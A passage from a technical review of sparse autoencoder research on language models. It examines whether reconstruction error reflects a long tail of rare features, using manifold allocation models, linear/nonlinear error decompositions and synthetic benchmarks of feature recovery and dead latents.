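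A proponent of the long-tail explanation could argue that each run learns a different sample of a very large population of features. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and measuring what share of a second catch is tagged. By the same method, if every feature were equally likely to get a latent, an overlap of 30% would imply 131,000/0.3, or about 440,000 features. The true number would be higher, because common features are more likely than rare ones to get a latent in every run.

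This estimate is valid only if the latents that do not recur represent separate features, and there is evidence that many do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one would appear in another run. The latents that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that did not recur contributed little individually, and most responded to infrequent surface details of the text, such as particular word forms.

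Gerasimov and colleagues also found that these unstable latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur from one run to the next, although the latents at first look like the visible beginning of a long tail. In their synthetic model, every run recovered the same subspace for a feature with several dimensions but divided it among latents differently. The ecologist's method would count each division as another set of features, although there is only one feature.

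Whether two latents match also depends on whether one compares their directions or when they fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when their dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Splitting can produce the first case, for example if one latent represents a concept in news articles and another represents it in fiction. In practice, the two measures often agree. For the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that similarity of direction explained 87% of the variation in how similarly latents fire, among pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.5.

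Suvorikova and colleagues propose a comparison that lets one latent match several. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then move the weights of one dictionary onto those of another so that, overall, weight moves between latents that are as similar as possible. Two latents are similar if they fire on the same tokens with similar relative strengths. If a latent has split into three, some of its weight moves to each. If a general latent is affected by absorption, part of its weight moves to the specific latent that fires in its place. In one pair of dictionaries, about 99% of the weight of a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" moved to a single latent, but made up only 55% of that latent's weight.

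They applied this method to three small language models, with five seeds at each of two widths. The strongest latents, which together held half of the weight, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement between seeds. The weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. Relative to their weight, the weakest latents disagreed at least about five times as much as the strongest. A latent with low weight is not always rare, since it could fire often but faintly. Still, these results and those of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the latents most relevant to the long-tail explanation are also the ones that researchers can least reliably match to features.

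### When one manifold takes most of the latents

Feature manifolds can make a dictionary grow by millions of latents while it learns few new features. Michaud and colleagues analyse this by treating training as the division of a fixed budget of m latents among features. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, although they acknowledge that absorption violates the second assumption. The quantity to minimise is then

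loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = m

Here nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to feature i, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss each time that feature fires, including the sparsity penalty. For a discrete feature with a single direction, the loss drops with the first latent, and further latents don't lower it. For a manifold, the loss can keep falling as latents cover it more finely. When the researchers trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle, each firing on a small arc.

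Suppose now that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as n^(−β), and that the i-th most common feature fires with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so that the frequency exponent is 1 + α. In the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, or moving a latent from one feature to another would reduce the loss. This means that pᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)) has to be equal for all features with latents, which gives

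nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

The outcome depends on which of the two exponents is larger. If α is larger than β, the allocation falls off so steeply that the most common features take the same share of the latents at every width. The number of features with at least one latent grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide has latents for only five times as many features.

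If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to width. Michaud and colleagues consider this case benign, but the proportion can be small. In their formula, it approaches (β − α)/(1 + β) at large widths, so with a β of 0.05 and a frequency exponent just above 1, the dictionary finds about one feature for every 20 latents.

In the simulation where 100 million latents found only 3 million features, a single manifold was enough to cause the problem. The most common feature was a manifold, all the others were discrete, and the frequency exponent was 1.5. The other 97 million or so latents went to the manifold.

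A β of 0.05 reproduces this figure. If loss is measured in units of the manifold's firing frequency, the last latent added to the manifold lowers it by about βn^(−(1+β)), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A latent for the i-th most common feature lowers it by i^(−1.5), which falls to the same value at about the 3 millionth feature. Another latent on the manifold lowers the loss more than a latent for any feature rarer than that.

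Nearly all the added latents cover the same manifold, so an increase in latents doesn't show an increase in features. The rare features in the long tail are still absent, and would be even from a dictionary with more than enough latents for them.

Yet these absent features contribute almost none of the error. In the same calculation, with a β of 0.05, the manifold still has about 40% of its original loss after 97 million latents. All the features beyond the 3 millionth, even if there are infinitely many, add only about 0.1% of that original loss, which is about 0.3% of the total remaining loss. Adding latents for all of them would barely reduce the error. But someone who searched such a dictionary for missing features would find tens of millions of them, and could easily conclude that the long-tail explanation was right.

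Stitching would not reveal the mistake. Suppose a narrow dictionary has three latents for a circle, 120 degrees apart, and only one can fire at a time. For an activation halfway between two of them, either one leaves 75% of the energy unexplained. A latent from a wider dictionary that points straight at the activation has a similarity of only 0.5 to its neighbours, and inserting it lowers the error to 25%. It would count as novel on both measures, although the circle is not a new feature.

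### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they know neither the true frequencies of features nor the shapes of the manifolds in real networks. The rough estimates given earlier conflict. Both values of α from the scaling of language models exceed the β for hollow spheres, which would put dictionaries in the regime where latents accumulate on common features. However, the firing frequencies of latents would put α below zero.

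The shape of the manifolds may matter more than either estimate, since both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders needed only a handful of latents when the synthetic data also varied in distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues are less sure about manifolds with "ripples", which have few dimensions but bend through many dimensions of the activation space.

The researchers also looked for crowded latents directly. If thousands of latents covered a circle, neighbouring ones would point in almost exactly the same direction. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, most latents were closer to their nearest neighbour than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one the researchers examined, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of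 each such latent was dead. Many of the live ones fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether these latents had begun to cover a manifold during training before some of them died.

This makes it unlikely that many latents are crowded onto circles or other simple curves. It is much weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions, because latents have more room to spread out on them. By a rough calculation, 10,000 directions spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions are still at least 20 degrees apart, a similarity of about 0.94 or less. The loss kept falling as latents were added on spheres of about this size, so the check is weakest for the manifolds that would cause the most serious problem.

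In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) distinguish two ways of representing a manifold. A small group of latents can span the whole subspace that contains it, as in the experiments with varying distance, or many latents can each cover one region. They found that real dictionaries mix the two in a fragmented way, which they call dilution. Manifolds therefore take up more latents than necessary, but this does not show that they take up most of a dictionary.

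The days of the week show how hard it can be to count features in such cases. Bussmann and Leask told a reader that a single weekday latent in their 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one, which also has some latents that respond to several days. The reader had suggested checking how often the split latents fire together. Latents that often do probably describe positions in a shared subspace, while those that rarely do are more like separate alternatives.

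Earlier work had found that networks arrange the days of the week in a circle. Under the rule that a manifold counts as one feature, all these latents therefore represent a single feature. Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for such groups instead of examining latents one at a time. The published counts of novel latents do not group them this way, so they may overstate how many features a wider dictionary gains.

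## Splitting the error into predictable and unpredictable parts

Counting latents is difficult because nobody knows which of them match features. Another approach is to study the reconstruction error directly. Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error a linear formula can predict from the activation. Their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, also contains the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B. They argued that absent features are in the predictable part of the error, and that the unpredictable part probably comes from something else. In the dictionaries they fitted, this would mean that absent features account for at most 40% of the error. However, a long tail of rare features could produce much the same split.

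### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues used the same sample of about 247,000 tokens as for their width curve. For each dictionary, they fitted two regressions to the activations on 150,000 of these tokens and tested them on the other 97,000:

- The first finds the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to the error vector, x − x̂. They call Bx the linear part of the error and the remainder, x − x̂ − Bx, the nonlinear part.
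- The second finds the vector a that brings a · x as close as possible to the squared length of the error.

They did this for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, and less for wider dictionaries and those with a higher L0. The regression did more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression only made up for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

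The second regression did better, predicting 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though its accuracy dropped in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss, did much worse except in the first few layers.

Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the errors consist mostly of absent features. Suppose that all features are perpendicular and that absent feature i always has strength sᵢ when it is active. Let a be the sum of the absent features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Then a · x is the sum of sᵢ² over the absent features active on the token, which equals the squared length of the error. The prediction remains good if strengths vary. The correlation is 0.90 when they follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 (the paper reports 0.73, but its formula gives 0.90).

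This argument is limited because the regression explains how the error's length varies between tokens, not what the error is made of. In 3,584 dimensions, the squared length of evenly spread Gaussian noise typically varies by only about 2% from token to token. A large noise component would therefore add nearly the same amount to every token's error, and the regression's constant term would absorb it. The regression's high accuracy suggests that something like rare features makes the error larger on some tokens, but those features could still be a minor part of the error.

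### The breakdown at layer 20

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 of the total variance at every width when L0 was about 60. Only the linear part shrank as dictionaries widened. Engels and colleagues combined this with their fitted curve for the total error, which levels off at 0.186, to divide the error into three:

| Width | Total FVU | Absent features | Rest of the linear part | Nonlinear part |
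|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 (40%) | 0.064 (21%) | 0.122 (39%) |
| 65,536 | 0.267 | 0.081 (30%) | 0.064 (24%) | 0.122 (46%) |
| 262,144 | 0.238 | 0.052 (22%) | 0.064 (27%) | 0.122 (51%) |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 (15%) | 0.064 (29%) | 0.122 (56%) |

*Calculated from the published fits. Percentages are shares of the reconstruction error.*

On this breakdown, the long-tail explanation is false for all of these dictionaries, and increasingly so for the wider ones.

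They had two reasons for placing absent features in the linear part of the error. First, they modeled the error as the sum of absent features, a dense component and introduced error. If the absent features lie in directions that the captured features don't use, a linear map can recover them exactly. They assumed that a linear map cannot predict introduced error, because that error depends on which latents the encoder activates, which is not a linear function of the activation. Second, widening a dictionary gives latents to features that were absent, so if only the linear part shrinks, the absent features must have been in that part.

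Engels and colleagues also tested the method on data with a known composition. They treated the reconstructions from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents as if they were activations, then passed them through the dictionary again with some latents hidden to imitate absent features. They added Gaussian noise to the data to imitate a dense component, and to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The method's two estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amount of noise each was meant to measure, and 0.10 and 0.14 with the amount of the other kind.

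Even when the split works, it cannot distinguish absent features from a dense component. A linear regression depends only on the covariances between the activation and the error, so Gaussian noise with the same covariances as a sum of rare features would be just as predictable. The floor of the fitted curve separates the two in the table, but it is uncertain for the reasons given earlier.

### How a long tail can look nonlinear

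The method failed in another trial, where Engels and colleagues generated data from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time and their sizes following a power law. They imitated a dictionary by hiding some of the directions, and they added no noise. All the error came from the hidden directions, so the nonlinear part should have been zero however many they hid. Instead, as that number changed, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together followed a parabola, lowest in the middle. They attributed this to random vectors being a poor imitation of real activations, as other researchers had also found.

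A short derivation, not taken from a published source, gives the same shape and shows why the failure matters for real data. Each activation, measured from the mean, is x = c + u, where c is the sum of the captured features and u is the sum of the absent ones. The derivation assumes that c and u are uncorrelated, that each spreads its variance evenly over all directions, and that the dictionary reproduces c perfectly, so the error is u. The total variance is set to 1, and t is the absent features' share of it.

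Since no direction differs from any other, the best linear map just multiplies the activation by some number b. The part of the error it leaves unpredicted is

u − bx = (1 − b)u − bc

which has variance (1 − b)²t + b²(1 − t). This is smallest when b = t, where it equals

(1 − t)²t + t²(1 − t) = t(1 − t)

The linear map therefore predicts only a fraction t of the absent features' variance, and the method labels the remaining t(1 − t) nonlinear. If absent features carry 20% of the variance, the nonlinear part is 0.16, so the method misclassifies 80% of an error made up entirely of absent features. The reconstruction and the linear prediction together explain 1 − t(1 − t) of the variance, a parabola with its minimum at t = 0.5.

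The map fails because its input contains only the total along each direction. When captured and absent features share a direction, the map can't separate their contributions, so it assigns the average share to the absent ones. A dictionary with 16,384 latents can easily cover all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's activations, which leaves no direction to absent features alone.

The derivation also undermines the inference that absent features make up only the part of the error that shrinks as a dictionary widens. Suppose a wider dictionary reduces the absent features' share from 0.6 to 0.4. The linear part falls from 0.36 to 0.16, while the nonlinear part stays at 0.24, even though it also consists entirely of absent features.

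### Comparing the prediction with Gemma

An evenly spread tail does not fit the Gemma results. Given the fitted total errors, it would produce a nonlinear part of 0.214 at 16,384 latents, falling to 0.171 at a million, but the measured value is roughly flat at about 0.122. With such a tail, the linear map would predict 31% of the error at the smallest width and 22% at the largest, whereas the measured values imply about 61% and 44%.

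But an even spread is the worst case for the method. If absent features have a larger share of the variance in some directions than in others, the linear map can use the difference. Let vⱼ be the fraction of the total variance that lies along direction j, and tⱼ the absent features' share of the variance in that direction. If the captured and absent parts are also uncorrelated between directions, the nonlinear part is

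v₁t₁(1 − t₁) + v₂t₂(1 − t₂) + …

For a given total error, the nonlinear part can range from zero, when no direction contains both kinds of feature, to the value for an even spread. A nonlinear part of 0.122 is well within that range.

The flatness is also easy to reproduce without a dense component or introduced error. Suppose that 30% of the variance lies in directions that the dictionary represents poorly. With 16,384 latents, absent features account for 78% of the variance in those directions and 11% elsewhere. With a million latents, the shares fall to 56% and 7%. The total FVU then falls from 0.31 to 0.22, as it does on Gemma, while the nonlinear part stays at 0.12.

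These shares were chosen to fit, so the example is not evidence that Gemma's activations are like this. It does show that the nonlinear part could be flat even if the error consisted entirely of absent features. The result rules out a tail spread evenly over all directions, but it does not show how much of the 0.122 comes from absent features.

Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part decreases somewhat with width, rather than staying flat, at an earlier and a later layer of each Gemma model. They had few dictionaries to compare at those layers. One would expect this decrease if some of the nonlinear part came from absent features.

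Nonlinear error may also come from having too few active latents. If L0 is too small, the same feature can be part of the reconstruction on one token and part of the error on another, depending on what else is active. A linear map can't predict this kind of error well. This would explain why the nonlinear part falls as L0 rises, and why it is constant only among dictionaries with about the same L0.

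Repeating the successful test with a much wider dictionary would help. That test used about 16,000 latents, or fewer than five directions per dimension, compared with 25 in the random trial. The long-tail explanation requires far more than either. Researchers could take a dictionary with a million latents, hide all but the 16,384 most active, and see how much of the hidden part the regression labels nonlinear. This would measure the misclassification for features that resemble those in real activations.

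### Tests on the two parts

If the linear part contains the absent features and the nonlinear part does not, the two parts should behave differently. Engels and colleagues tested this in several ways.

First, they repeated the length regression on each part. The squared length of the nonlinear part was noticeably harder to predict than that of the linear part, which suggested to them that the nonlinear part is not a sparse sum of features.

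They then trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,000 latents, where the two parts were about equal in size. Training ran for about 100 million tokens. The new dictionaries reached an FVU of about 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. To compare how interpretable the latents were, they had Llama 3.1 70B explain 1,000 latents from each dictionary and use each explanation to predict where the latent fires. The predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

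Both results are in the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but the same differences could arise without any introduced error. In the evenly spread case, the linear part is tx, a scaled-down copy of the activation. A dictionary trained on it would relearn the common features the original dictionary already captured, which are probably the easiest to learn and interpret. The nonlinear part is (1 − t)u − tc, which contains the absent features and the captured ones with their signs reversed. The measured cosine similarity of 0.5 suggests that the real linear part is only partly a copy of the activation, but that may be enough to explain a difference of 5 points.

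The gap is also small compared with the variance each dictionary explains, which is 41% for the nonlinear part and 46% for the linear part. One might expect a larger gap if one part were made of features and the other of the autoencoder's own mistakes. A baseline would make these numbers easier to interpret. For example, one could train a third dictionary on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the nonlinear part and check whether it explains less variance.

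Engels and colleagues also tested how each part of the error affects the network's predictions. Replacing activations with reconstructions makes the predictions worse, and adding back either part of the error partly restores them. The improvement from each part was roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part perhaps contributed slightly more than its share. The nonlinear part therefore affects the predictions, but this doesn't show where it comes from. Adding it back moves the reconstruction closer to the true activation whether it consists of missing features or of distortions that the autoencoder introduced.

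*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, an online post about Gemma 2 2B, describes a more drastic effect. It studied the parts of the network that make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the reconstruction errors from this circuit made its performance collapse completely. The experiment did not separate the linear and nonlinear parts of the errors, so either could be responsible.

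Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the nonlinear part from other dictionaries' reconstructions. Dictionaries for earlier components of the network explained only 4–14% of it. The dictionary's own reconstruction explained 50%, but they warned that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear part is calculated from that reconstruction. The figure therefore may not mean that the autoencoder caused the nonlinear error. A pure tail would produce a similar result, since the captured features appear in its nonlinear part with a minus sign. The reconstruction would be expected to explain 31% of the nonlinear part for an evenly spread tail and about 40% in the uneven example above.

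### A stronger encoder

The most direct test of introduced error is to improve the autoencoder without changing its dictionary. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents in one step and may choose the wrong ones or give them the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time to fit each activation as closely as it can. They kept the directions and the number of active latents the same.

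| | Original encoder | Gradient pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted FVU at 16,384 latents | 0.311 | 0.303 |
| Fitted FVU at 1,048,576 latents | 0.219 | 0.190 |
| Floor of the fitted curve | 0.186 | 0.136 |
| Nonlinear part | 0.122 | 0.117 |
| Gap between the floor and the nonlinear part | 0.064 | 0.019 |

The nonlinear part barely changed, so poor choices by the encoder cause little of it. It could still come from the dictionary's directions, the limit on L0, or absent features that the method misclassifies.

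More surprisingly, the floor fell by more than a quarter, although the network, the directions and the L0 were unchanged. In the breakdown, the gap between the floor and the nonlinear part represents the dense component. That component belongs to the network's activations, so its size cannot depend on the encoder. Yet the estimate of its size fell by 70%. Either much of the gap was error that the original encoder introduced, or the fitted floors are too uncertain for the difference between them to mean much. Engels and colleagues suggest that pursuit may remove "easy" linear errors such as shrinkage, which would mean that the linear part included some introduced error.

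This also weakens the earlier conclusion from the width curve. With the original encoder, adding latents beyond a million could remove at most 15% of the remaining error. With gradient pursuit, the limit estimated from the fitted curve rises to 28%, which is more favourable to the long-tail explanation but still well short of the majority it requires.

### Large errors on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared the errors of different dictionaries token by token. For each pair of layer-20 dictionaries with an L0 of about 60, they looked for a single number that turns the narrower dictionary's squared error on each token into the wider one's. This worked well, though less so when the widths were further apart. So wide dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones.

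They explained the pattern with their model of the error. If the dense component and introduced error are roughly the same at every width and make up most of the error, each token's error should change little between widths. They illustrated this on 100 tokens with seven dictionaries, ranging from 16,000 to a million latents. As the dictionaries got wider, the linear part of the error got shorter, while the length of the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant on each token.

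A long tail would also produce correlated errors across dictionary widths. In the billion-feature example with an exponent of 1, the average token has 11.0 features missing from the dictionary at a width of 16,384 and 6.9 at a width of a million. If features occur independently, the narrower dictionary's error predicts about 63% of the variation in the wider one's. Real features don't occur independently, and a token in a dense technical passage may have many rare features at once, which would strengthen the correlation.

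If widening a dictionary couldn't reduce the nonlinear part of its error, the size of that part in a narrow dictionary should help predict the error of a wider one. Engels and colleagues added it to the prediction and reduced the unexplained variance by at most 5%. That is a small gain for something that supposedly makes up more than half of the wider dictionary's error, though the total error may already contain most of the same information.

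The tokens that sparse autoencoders reconstruct poorly also tend to be difficult for another sparse method. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa, which replaces a network's attention layers with a large set of sparsely active units. On about 10,000 tokens in three layers of the small model Pythia-160M, the sizes of Lorsa's errors were correlated with those of a sparse autoencoder. Because Lorsa must predict what the attention heads do rather than reconstruct their output, mistakes specific to one method would be unlikely to recur in the other. Still, both methods allow only a few units to be active at once, so the shared difficulty could come from rare features, from a dense component or from tokens with too many active features.

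### Later work on the linear and nonlinear parts

More recent work suggests that activations do contain dense structure, but of a kind that dictionaries can partly represent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents that fire on a large share of tokens are often meaningful, not just artifacts of training. Engels and Tegmark also worked on the paper, and its argument doesn't fit neatly into their earlier model, in which a sparse dictionary cannot learn the dense component.

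In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained a linear map alongside dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to capture dense structure separately. The map can pass on only 24 dimensions of the activation. Adding it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing from the activations what the map had learned multiplied the network's loss by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance multiplied it by only 2.8, although the two sets of directions are nearly the same.

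This component is too small to be everything that Engels and colleagues call dense. Ordinary dictionaries also represent much of it already, though inefficiently. When Deng and colleagues removed the 787 latents most closely aligned with it, the loss rose by a factor of only 2.9, and they take this as a sign that many other latents carry the same information. The main problem for an ordinary dictionary may therefore be that the component takes up active latents it could otherwise use for sparse features. If so, adding a dense channel would remove some of the error that looks like a long tail or a shortage of active latents. Measuring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error with and without the channel would test this.

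*Resurrecting the Salmon* applied the method of Engels and colleagues to dictionaries trained only on medical text, again at layer 20 of Gemma 2 models. These dictionaries had a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones, and a linear map could predict less of it. The paper interprets this as a sign that the medical dictionaries had learned most of the linear features in their domain, leaving an error that is more purely nonlinear.

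By the derivation above, an error made entirely of absent features would show the same pattern. If an evenly spread tail shrinks from 30% of the variance to 15%, the predictable share of the error falls from 30% to 15%, and the nonlinear share rises from 70% to 85%. The error should therefore become smaller and less predictable as a dictionary captures more features, whether or not it has captured nearly all of them.

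## Testing the method where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so the tests so far could only infer which ones a dictionary lacks. Researchers who generate synthetic activations choose the features themselves, so they can give a dictionary one latent for every feature and check whether it learns the rare ones. If it doesn't, the reason cannot be that the dictionary is too narrow.

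### How the benchmark works

*SynthSAEBench* describes a standard source of such activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start random, and an optimisation step then pushes them apart. On average, a feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features would overlap about this much in a network the size of Gemma-2-2b.

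A program builds each activation in four steps:

1. It draws the active features. Firing frequencies run from 0.4 down to 0.0005 and follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Weak random correlations make some features fire together more or less often than chance.
2. It enforces a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and only one of four siblings can fire at a time. The program raises the children's initial frequencies to make up for the firings this removes.
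3. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up, along with a small constant vector.

About 34 features are active at a time, and *SynthSAEBench* reports that about 25 of these are among the 4,096 most common. The rarer three quarters of the features therefore make up roughly a quarter of those active at a time.

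Two scores measure how well a dictionary recovers the features. Alignment pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall, and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is how often the feature is present when the latent fires, and recall is how often the latent fires when the feature is present. A latent that fires on every occurrence of the feature but is wrong half the time it fires has an F1 of 0.67.

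### Results with too few latents

The standard test trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. The dictionary size is based on the assumption that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than there are features. The test compares five designs, three of them new to this report. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Matryoshka autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, which encourages those latents to learn common features. Matching pursuit has no separate encoder and, like gradient pursuit, picks latents one at a time.

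Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1, about 0.88, although they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit had the lowest error but recovered the features badly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but aligned less well with the true features. It was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, so its low error was a poor measure of how many features it had found.

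The researchers also trained a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true labels. These classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.974. A latent's encoder is also a linear readout with a threshold, so it could in principle do as well. Most of the shortfall for common features must therefore come from how the dictionaries learn, or from having too few latents, which tends to make them combine several features in one latent.

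### One latent for every feature

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) removed the shortage of latents by training dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the 16,384 features. They also switched off the scaling of child features' strengths. Their method is BeFOND, and "mean-field" is a related method that uses a standard optimiser.

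| Method | Alignment | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Mean-field | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 |
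| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |

*Averages of three runs, except for the modified designs, which had one run each.*

The three designs at the top missed most of the rare features, even though there were enough latents for each feature to have its own. They were also poor at detecting common features, so rarity made an existing problem worse. They had plenty of data, since even a feature that fires once in 2,000 samples appears about 100,000 times in 200 million.

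Matching pursuit detected the rarest features slightly better than the average feature, so being this rare does not in itself prevent a feature from being detected. In Vafaii and colleagues' runs with 4,096 latents, matching pursuit's alignment was slightly below JumpReLU's (0.71 against 0.74). The ranking of methods in a narrow dictionary is therefore a poor guide to which would find the rare features in a wide one.

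The modified designs include measures to keep latents in use. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, training periodically restarted inactive latents in the direction of the current reconstruction error. BatchTopK instead reserved a place for each latent's strongest activation in every batch. JumpReLU's F1 on the rarest quarter rose from 0.19 to 0.73, and Matryoshka's doubled. Vafaii and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule and the target L0, which for Matryoshka had been only 20, so restarting latents may not explain all of the improvement.

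JumpReLU dictionaries with 4,096 latents had at most two dead ones. Those with four times as many latents had only about twice as many live ones, even though thousands of features still had no good match. The share of dead latents also grew with width in the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The synthetic result shows that this share can grow while a dictionary still has many features left to learn.

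### How a rare feature loses its latent

Suppose a latent already fires exactly when its feature does, with strength 1, and only its direction d still differs from the feature's direction w. The error on those tokens pulls d towards w, and all other tokens have no effect. If the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient is

p(d − w)

where p is the firing frequency. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, the gap shrinks as e^(−ηpt) over time t. The rarest features in the benchmark therefore take 800 times as long to learn as the most common one.

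Most sparse autoencoders train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Under simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues prove that Adam still leaves a ratio of at least the square root of the original ratio, or about 28 here. For 16 million features with a frequency exponent of 1, the ratio would be at least 4,000.

This calculation assumes that the latent already responds to the right feature. A new latent points in a random direction, and in 768 dimensions its cosine similarity to any given feature is typically about 0.036. A rare feature of strength 4 therefore changes the latent's input by about 0.14. All the other active features together change it by about 1, because the benchmark's activations have an average length of 28 and 28/√768 is about 1. At first, the latent barely responds to the rare feature, and few training examples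 can move it towards that feature.

Meanwhile, the latent may stop firing. Under a TopK rule, it competes with latents that already match common features and have inputs of around 4 or 5. If it is never among the top k, its output and gradient are always zero, so its weights don't change. The same happens to a ReLU latent whose input is always negative.

Latents can also die for reasons unrelated to rarity. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many deaths to the mean of the activations, μ. Before training, a latent's input is

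e · x = e · μ + e · (x − μ)

The first term is the same on every token. If it is negative and large enough, the second term can never make the latent fire. The share of latents silenced this way depends on γ, the length of the mean divided by the overall size of the variation around it. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, ReLU alone keeps a share of about Φ(−4.26/γ) silent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is almost zero when γ is 1, 20% when it is 5 and 39% when it is 15. Under a TopK rule that keeps 64 of 8,192 latents, about 98% are silent when γ is 15.

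Simon and colleagues found that γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well across 454 combinations of model and layer. Subtracting the mean before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. On another protein model, ESM3, a dictionary trained this way recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. A researcher who had only the uncentred dictionaries could easily have blamed their width for the missing concepts. Failing to subtract the mean probably matters less for language models, since the researchers trained dictionaries without dead latents on every one they tried.

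Crowded feature directions also cause latents to die. Vafaii and colleagues compressed the benchmark's features from 768 dimensions into 256 without changing their frequencies, and about 30% of the latents in a 4,096-latent JumpReLU dictionary died. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) tests an extreme case with 1,024 features, 16 of them active at a time. Few latents died when the feature directions were independent, but a TopK autoencoder lost over 95% of its latents when all the directions shared a large common component. A design that penalises rarely used latents more heavily and adds a penalty on squared activity reduced the loss to about 41%. The average feature fired on 1.6% of samples, so rarity was not the main problem. The shared component may also have given the activations a large mean, in which case the deaths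 are partly due to the effect that Simon and colleagues describe.

A latent that survives may still mix the rare feature with another one. If the rare feature fires only alongside a common one, the sparsity rule favours a single latent that points along their sum, as in absorption. About two thirds of the benchmark's features have a parent that is always active when they are. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the merged latent can still detect the rare feature, but its cosine similarity to that feature's true direction is 0.71.

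A rare feature can also disappear into the common feature's latent. If it accompanies a fraction q of the common feature's firings, tilting the common latent towards it by an amount β gives an average squared error of

(1 − q)β² + q(1 − β)²

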